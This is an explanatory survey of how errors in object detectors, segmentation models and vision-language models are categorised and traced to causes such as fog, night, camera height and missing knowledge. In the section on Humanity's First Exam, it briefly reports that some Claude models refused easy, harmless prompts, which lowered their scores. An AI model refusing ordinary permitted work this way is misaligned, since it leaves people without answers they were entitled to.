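| Missed | 1, 0.67, 0.60 | 4 | 56.7 | 11.3 |
| All three | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 100 | 54.7 |

The misplaced box lowers the score the most because repairing it both removes a false box and finds another car. The three separate gains add up to 43.7 points rather than 54.7 because each repair adds more after the others have been made. Repairing the shadow last would gain 15 points instead of 9.7. An earlier tool made the repairs one after another, which exaggerated the effect of whichever error it repaired last, so Bolya and colleagues start each repair from the detector's original output.

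Missed objects lowered the COCO score of Mask R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, by 7.0 points, location errors by 6.2, background errors by 4.1 and class errors by 3.3. These figures depend on the IoU required for a correct box, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the loss from location errors to 31.6 points. Newer detectors still often miss small objects. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) tested a newer detector on drone photographs and found that missed objects lowered its score by 10.2 points and background errors by 6.4.

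Bad annotations also cause some of these apparent errors. Bolya and colleagues traced 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO to bad annotations, such as unlabelled doughnuts. They also traced 30 of its 100 most confident location errors to bad annotations.

The name of an error category can also suggest the wrong fix. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that TIDE's location errors mostly come from the part of the detector that assigns classes. For example, a detector might draw a good box around a car but give it a lower score than a bad one, and training it to place boxes more precisely would then not help much.

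### Boundaries, extents and whole segments

In segmentation, a ragged outline and a completely overlooked pedestrian can cost the same number of pixels. Bernhard, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *What's Outside the Intersection?*, separate them by assigning every wrong pixel to one of three types:

- **Boundary errors** lie close to an outline that the model found but drew imprecisely. In Cityscapes, "close" means within about a dozen pixels.
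- **Extent errors** occur when the model found part of an object but left out a large piece, such as a pedestrian's legs, or extended the object much too far.
- **Segment errors** are whole regions with the wrong class. The predicted region doesn't overlap any correctly labelled part of the class, or the model missed the true region entirely.

Dividing each count by the same union that IoU uses gives shares that add up:

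IoU + boundary + extent + segment = 100%

PSPNet, an older network, had a mean IoU of 79.6% on Cityscapes and lost 8.4 points to boundary errors, 6.5 to extent errors and 5.6 to segment errors. On ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes with 150 classes instead of 19, it lost 9.3 points to boundary errors, 17.4 to extent errors and 30.8 to segment errors. Having more classes mainly produced more segment errors, while boundaries were nearly as good as on Cityscapes.

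The calculation treats each class separately, so one mistake can count as two types of error. If a model labels a whole pedestrian as road, this is a segment error for the person class. It is an extent error for the road class, because the mislabelled pixels join a stretch of real road. For an engineer worried about pedestrians, the figures for the person class are therefore more useful than the average across classes.

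Newer segmentation models often take a written description, such as "the man on the left", and mark the matching object. *SPiXSeg* (2026) does this with a vision-language model that selects small patches of the image. The patches do not follow outlines exactly, which lowers IoU by 11.1 points even when the selection is perfect. Selection errors lower it by another 7.0 points, of which 3.9 come from marking the wrong object or missing the right one and 2.2 from missing or extra pieces of the right object. On one set of descriptions that don't mention position, wrong or missed objects lower IoU by 10.8 points.

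### How shifts change the mix of errors

*Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022) points out that TIDE's categories exclude image properties such as lighting by design. A missed car therefore gets the same category at noon and at midnight. Shifts differ in how common they make each category.

Fog mainly makes detectors miss objects. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, added fog to clear photographs of small drones in the sky, using

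I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is a pixel's original colour, A the colour of the fog, d the distance on a scale from 0 to 1, and β the fog's density. In the densest fog, β is 3.6, so the most distant objects keep under 3% of their own colour. For detectors trained on clear images, recall fell much more sharply than precision, so they missed more drones but reported few false ones. Scores that require tightly placed boxes fell further than the score at an IoU of 0.5, so the detectors also located drones less accurately.

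Training on foggy images recovered much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that a large part of the drop came from unfamiliarity with fog rather than lost information. In one video, a detector trained on clear images had a tracking accuracy of 1 in clear air and 0 in the densest fog, where versions trained partly or wholly on foggy images reached about 0.57. However, the same formula generated the training and test fog, so the improvement may be smaller in real fog.

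The confidence threshold above which a detector reports a box also affects whether a shift appears as missed objects or false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) chose a threshold at which a detector missed 20% of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold until it again missed only 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. An engineer comparing day with night should therefore keep the threshold fixed, because the effect of changing it could be mistaken for a change in the kind of error that night conditions cause.

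Changing the camera's position has a very different effect on detectors that estimate an object's 3D position from a single image. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, trained such a detector on simulated street scenes viewed from car height, then raised the camera by 0.76 metres. They replaced parts of the detector's output with the correct values to see which errors mattered. The table gives the AP for boxes with a 3D overlap of at least 0.7.

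| Corrected output | Original height | Raised camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| Size of the object | 56.2 | 7.2 |
| Distance from the camera | 70.0 | 39.0 |
| Full position | 82.4 | 80.7 |

Correcting the object positions shrinks the gap between the two camera heights from 46.6 points to 1.7. The detector still found nearly as many objects from the raised camera but put them in the wrong place.

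Raising a camera by ΔH moves an object at distance z down the image by fΔH/z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 and the camera rises by 0.76 metres, a car 20 metres away moves down by 38 pixels. In the training images, objects lower in the picture were closer, so the detector underestimates the distance, by 0.63 metres on average. Kumar and colleagues also calculated distance from the camera's known height above the road. That estimate errs in the opposite direction, and averaging the two estimates improved performance at unfamiliar heights by more than 45%.

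In *MonoMIP* (2026), an error of only 10 centimetres in the assumed camera height lowered the AP of another single-camera detector by about 2 to 3 points. *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that shifting the centre of the image by 200 pixels barely affected detection, but changing the focal length by the same amount did much more damage, because focal length determines how size in the image relates to distance. A camera with a noisier sensor might mainly cause missed objects at night, so knowing only that the camera is new isn't enough to predict which errors will increase.

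## Types of error in models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model (VLM) can make more kinds of mistake than a model with fixed labels, because people also ask it for facts that the picture does not show. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM that was asked where a pictured insect is native to. The model could identify the insect as a pale tussock moth, but it answered the East Coast of North America, when the species comes from Asia and Europe. Another VLM mistook Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, for the Forbidden City and placed it in Beijing.

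A wrong answer to such a question has at least four possible sources:

- The image is too poor to show what the object is.
- The image is clear, but the model does not recognise the object.
- The model recognises the object but does not know the fact.
- The model knows the fact but does not retrieve it when it sees the object instead of reading its name.

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that some models' accuracy on factual questions fell by as much as 18% when a picture replaced a name. A network processes its input in successive layers, and the team found that useful information from the image arrives only in the deeper ones, which leaves few layers for finding the fact.

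An unseen visual condition, such as night, could explain why a model fails to recognise a moth in a photograph. It is a poor explanation when the model recognises the moth but gives the wrong continent, and more photographs of moths at night would probably not help.

### A test for each source of error

Vo and colleagues separate these sources with a series of tests, which they call an attribution tree. They used questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from PopVQA, the dataset Cohen and colleagues built, and questions about plants and animals from iNaturalist. They dropped yes/no questions and any question that one of their models could answer with a blank white picture. This left 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 from iNaturalist. Each model then goes through the tree separately:

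1. **Recognition.** The model answers whether the insect in the image is a pale tussock moth, then answers the same question with the names of three other insects. It must say yes to the correct name and no to all three distractors. A model that always says yes fails, and one that answers at random passes only one time in 16. Failing gives the label "unknown entity".
2. **Visual evidence.** The two datasets contain few poor images, so the team makes some from images the model has recognised. It applies blur, noise, compression and lower resolution together, at four increasing strengths, and asks about the correct name again after each. The first version that the model no longer recognises gets the label "visual-evidence failure". If the model still recognises the strongest version, the image does not get this label.
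3. **Answer.** If the model recognised the original image, it answers the factual question. A language model compares its answer with the reference, and a correct answer counts as a success.
4. **Naming the entity.** If the answer is wrong, the team puts the name in the question. "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?", with the picture still available. A correct answer now gives the label "unrecallable fact", and another wrong one gives "unknown fact".

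The degradation test starts with a sharp photograph, but an engineer diagnosing a failure usually has only the blurred photograph that the model got wrong, so the test cannot be run on it. The test also doesn't distinguish lost detail from unfamiliarity, since a model that fails on a blurred moth might learn to recognise it if trained on more blurred images.

### Unknown facts and matched help

The four models were Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives the range across the models as a share of all questions, including those they answered correctly. It excludes the artificially degraded images.

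| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | 37–38% | 51–64% |
| Unknown entity | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Correct answer | at most 35% | at most 21% |

Unknown facts were usually the most common cause of error. Gemma did best on PopVQA, with 34.9% correct, and unknown facts made up about 57% of its errors there. All four models are small and open, and larger ones would probably know more of the facts. Removing questions that a model could answer without the picture also removed some easy ones.

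Vo and colleagues warn that the labels describe how a model behaved in these tests and "should not be interpreted as causal ground truth". The recognition test asks a model only to confirm a name, which is easier than coming up with it, so a model might say yes to "pale tussock moth" without being able to name the moth itself. If it then answers correctly once the question contains the name, the tree labels the error as a retrieval failure, although the difficulty may have been recognition. They also note that a model may recognise an entity too coarsely to answer a detailed question about it.

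To test whether the labels are useful, the team trained small classifiers to predict them from each model's internal numbers before it started to answer. The classifiers were very good at telling artificially degraded images from unknown entities, with an average precision-recall score of 97.0, compared with 31.4 for guessing. They could barely tell unknown facts from unrecallable ones, scoring 53.5, compared with 49.8 for guessing.

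The predicted label then determined what help the model got from GPT-5:

| Predicted failure | Help from GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | a repaired image |
| Unknown entity | the entity's name and a short description |
| Unrecallable fact | the question rewritten to include the name the model itself had given |
| Unknown fact | one to three relevant facts |

Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points across the eight combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3, for example, went from 6.3% to 45.6% on iNaturalist. In most combinations, the largest part of the gain came from questions labelled as unknown facts, where GPT-5 supplied information close to the answer. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from GPT-5's knowledge rather than the accuracy of the diagnosis. Giving every question the same factual help would show how much the matching adds.

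### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

The strongest models have far broader knowledge than these four, but they still misread simple pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Images appear in 316 of the prompts. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variants that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. At least three of four people solved each seed, typically in about a minute.

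Each model answered every prompt six times. The strictest score is the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt in a family, are all correct. If c of the six answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

C(c,4) / C(6,4)

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. This is 1 if all six are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. The family's score is the product of these values for its four prompts, so a single wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%.

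The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score, which requires all 16 tries at a prompt to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. If errors were independent, a model that was right on 97% of tries would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because a model's errors tend to fall on the same few prompts.

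These figures do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one model in a test panel had failed. Most of the pictures were also AI-generated, though people did well on the visual seeds.

### What went wrong in Humanity's First Exam

Of 58,752 answers, 5,823 failed, and 95% of the failures were wrong answers. Nearly all the rest were refusals or answers that reached the length limit. Refusals occurred only in Anthropic's models and lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points. An engineer looking for a visual cause should set refusals aside first, since a safety filter may have stopped the model from answering correctly.

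Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers. For each prompt that a model got wrong, Claude read one of that model's failed answers along with the question, the reference answer and any image. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%.

It also marked features that could occur with any cause:

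- In 40% of the failed combinations of model and prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. This was true of 173 of the 303 counting errors.
- In 16%, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as keys bunched on a ring. These cases were concentrated in 53 prompts.

Some errors had little to do with images. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. Models, mostly the smallest ones, also failed 132 times to carry out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

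A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of wrong answers to perception. Both judges were also among the models under test, and people only spot-checked the labels, so the judges could share some mistakes. But a separate experiment supports the main finding. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic prompts but by only 3.1 on visual ones. If most visual errors came from careless reasoning, the visual score should have fallen more.

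The error type "visual perception" describes what the model got wrong but doesn't explain why. Keys overlap in many ordinary photographs, so a miscounted bunch of keys is weak evidence that an unseen visual condition caused the error.

### Counting and reading text

Counting is even harder for models on *HumanSightBench*, a set of 2,876 questions. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that three people each answered correctly on their own within 60 seconds, and removed any that could be answered without the picture. A question counts as solved if a model gets it right at least once in three tries, which is much more lenient than the strict score in *Humanity's First Exam*. Even so, the best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6%.

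| Skill | Questions | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% |
| Reading the content of a text | 137 | 45.3% |
| Recognising characters | 484 | 66.9% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 78.7% |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 89.9% |

The scores are low partly because the team dropped questions that were too easy for models. The paper doesn't specify which models it used to choose them or how many questions it dropped, so readers can't infer from the scores how often models miscount in ordinary use. The differences between skills are more informative, though dropping easy questions may have affected some skills more than others.

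The examples suggest several types of error. Four models read the made-up word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. They replaced an unfamiliar word with a familiar one, which looks like the opposite of a model failing because an object is unfamiliar. When asked how many rings matched a marked ring in colour, the same models gave answers from 16 to 171. The correct answer was 106, and counting that many in 60 seconds must have been hard for people too. All four models also said that a fox with its head facing forward was looking at the viewer, although its eyes were turned to the left.

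Su and colleagues caution that their checks "do not isolate perception as the causal source of incorrect answers". A model may also misunderstand the task, reason badly or answer in the wrong format, and the language model that grades the answers may grade them incorrectly.

### Small models and blurred images

Developers often compress VLMs to run on phones, cars or robots. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, with SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model. Both answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and captioned 2,000 images from COCO. GPT-4o then sorted 100 failures for each model and dataset into five categories:

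- **Object blindness**: the model misses a prominent object.
- **Semantic drift**: it identifies the object but gets its colour, number or action wrong.
- **Prior bias**: it gives an answer that would be plausible for such a scene but is wrong for this image.
- **Spatial error**: it gets a position, layout or count wrong.
- **Other**: none of these clearly fits.

Semantic drift and spatial error overlap, because counting errors can fall under either. The table gives counts calculated from Erol's percentages.

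| Category | SmolVLM2, questions | Qwen, questions | SmolVLM2, captions | Qwen, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Semantic drift | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
| Prior bias | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial error | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

The smaller model more often missed objects in its captions, while the larger one more often described them wrongly. But GPT-4o was given only the text, so it could not check what was visible. One example of object blindness is Qwen's caption "Two individuals wait at a bus stop". The reference caption describes two women waiting at a bench by a street. Without the image, it is hard to say that Qwen missed anything.

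All these failures came from unaltered images. To test corruption, Erol applied one strength of blur to 100 images that both models had got right, and each model then got three wrong. These are too few failures to show whether blur changes the kinds of error or affects one model more than the other.

Erol calculated confidence from the probabilities that a model gave to the words or word pieces in its answer. Qwen's average confidence on VQAv2 was 0.999, and all 2,000 answers scored at least 0.9, but only 55.6% were correct. Methods that use low confidence to find hard images would find almost none here.

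The wording of a question can also cause errors. After SmolVLM2 had identified an object in an image, Erol asked it whether it was true that the object was not shown. SmolVLM2 wrongly said yes in all 100 trials with COCO images, compared with 14 for Qwen. An engineer who saw only those answers might conclude that SmolVLM2 couldn't identify the objects.

### Different answers to nearly the same image

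A VLM may also answer correctly about one image and incorrectly about a nearly identical one. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, slightly changed the exposure of pictures that accompany multi-step questions. The final answer changed on 9.6% of questions for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that moving or cropping the picture changed at least one of a small Qwen model's answers for 16–17% of images, and adding text to the picture did so for about 24%. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that shifting the image by a few pixels or harmlessly rewording the question could change a model's answer.

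This seems to happen partly because a VLM produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the next. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, two answers about a robot were identical until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", after which they reached different conclusions. The probabilities of the two most likely tokens were less than 0.3 apart in 93% of the places where two such answers diverged, compared with only 12% of other tokens. When the probabilities are close, a tiny change in the image can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that token.

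Newer models are more consistent. On the strict score in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-5.5 reached 51.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92.4%. Part of this difference arises because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that GPT-5.5 or another panel model had failed.

Because a VLM can give different answers to the same question, a single pair of images is weak evidence that a condition caused a failure. Suppose a VLM has an 80% chance of being right about any street, whatever the light. If an engineer asks once about the day version of each street and once about the night version, the model will be right by day and wrong by night for about 16% of streets (0.8 × 0.2), even though darkness has no effect. Running the model several times on each version, as suggested earlier, reduces the risk of wrongly blaming darkness.

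Repeated tries show how much answers vary on the same image, but not how much they change when the image is edited slightly. The earlier control, which regenerates the street images without darkening them, can measure that change. In the example, the control turned ten right answers wrong, while the night edit turned 40 wrong. Perhaps ten of those 40 would have changed after almost any edit, so they are poor examples of errors caused by darkness.

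A more severe corruption does not always lower a model's score more. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that glass blur, which distorts an image as frosted glass does, lowered Gemma3-12B's score by 8.9 points at low severity but only 4.6 at medium severity. Loss of detail alone should make the stronger blur at least as harmful, so the difference may come from chance changes in the answers or from the two versions distorting the image differently.

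Near-identical prompts can also help rule out a cause. Among the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, 61% to 85% of the four-prompt families with any failure had errors on only one prompt. If a model always counts overlapping keys correctly in three pictures but fails on a fourth, overlap alone does not explain the failure. Something particular to the fourth picture may explain it, especially if other models fail on it too. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three prompts combined.

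An unseen condition can make answers less stable, for instance by making the most likely tokens nearly equal in probability more often. An engineer can test for this by making the same tiny changes to day and night images and comparing how often the answers change. If they change much more often for night images, darkness probably makes the model less certain, even if it gets many of those images right. This comparison needs no labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models are right much more often when their answers are stable.

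But stable answers can still be wrong, as with "grito". *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions by asking pairs of opposite questions about the same image. GPT-5 gave logically consistent answers to 92% of the pairs, but on 31% of all pairs both answers were consistent but wrong. A search for unstable answers would miss a condition that makes a model reliably wrong, so some stable answers also need checking against correct labels.
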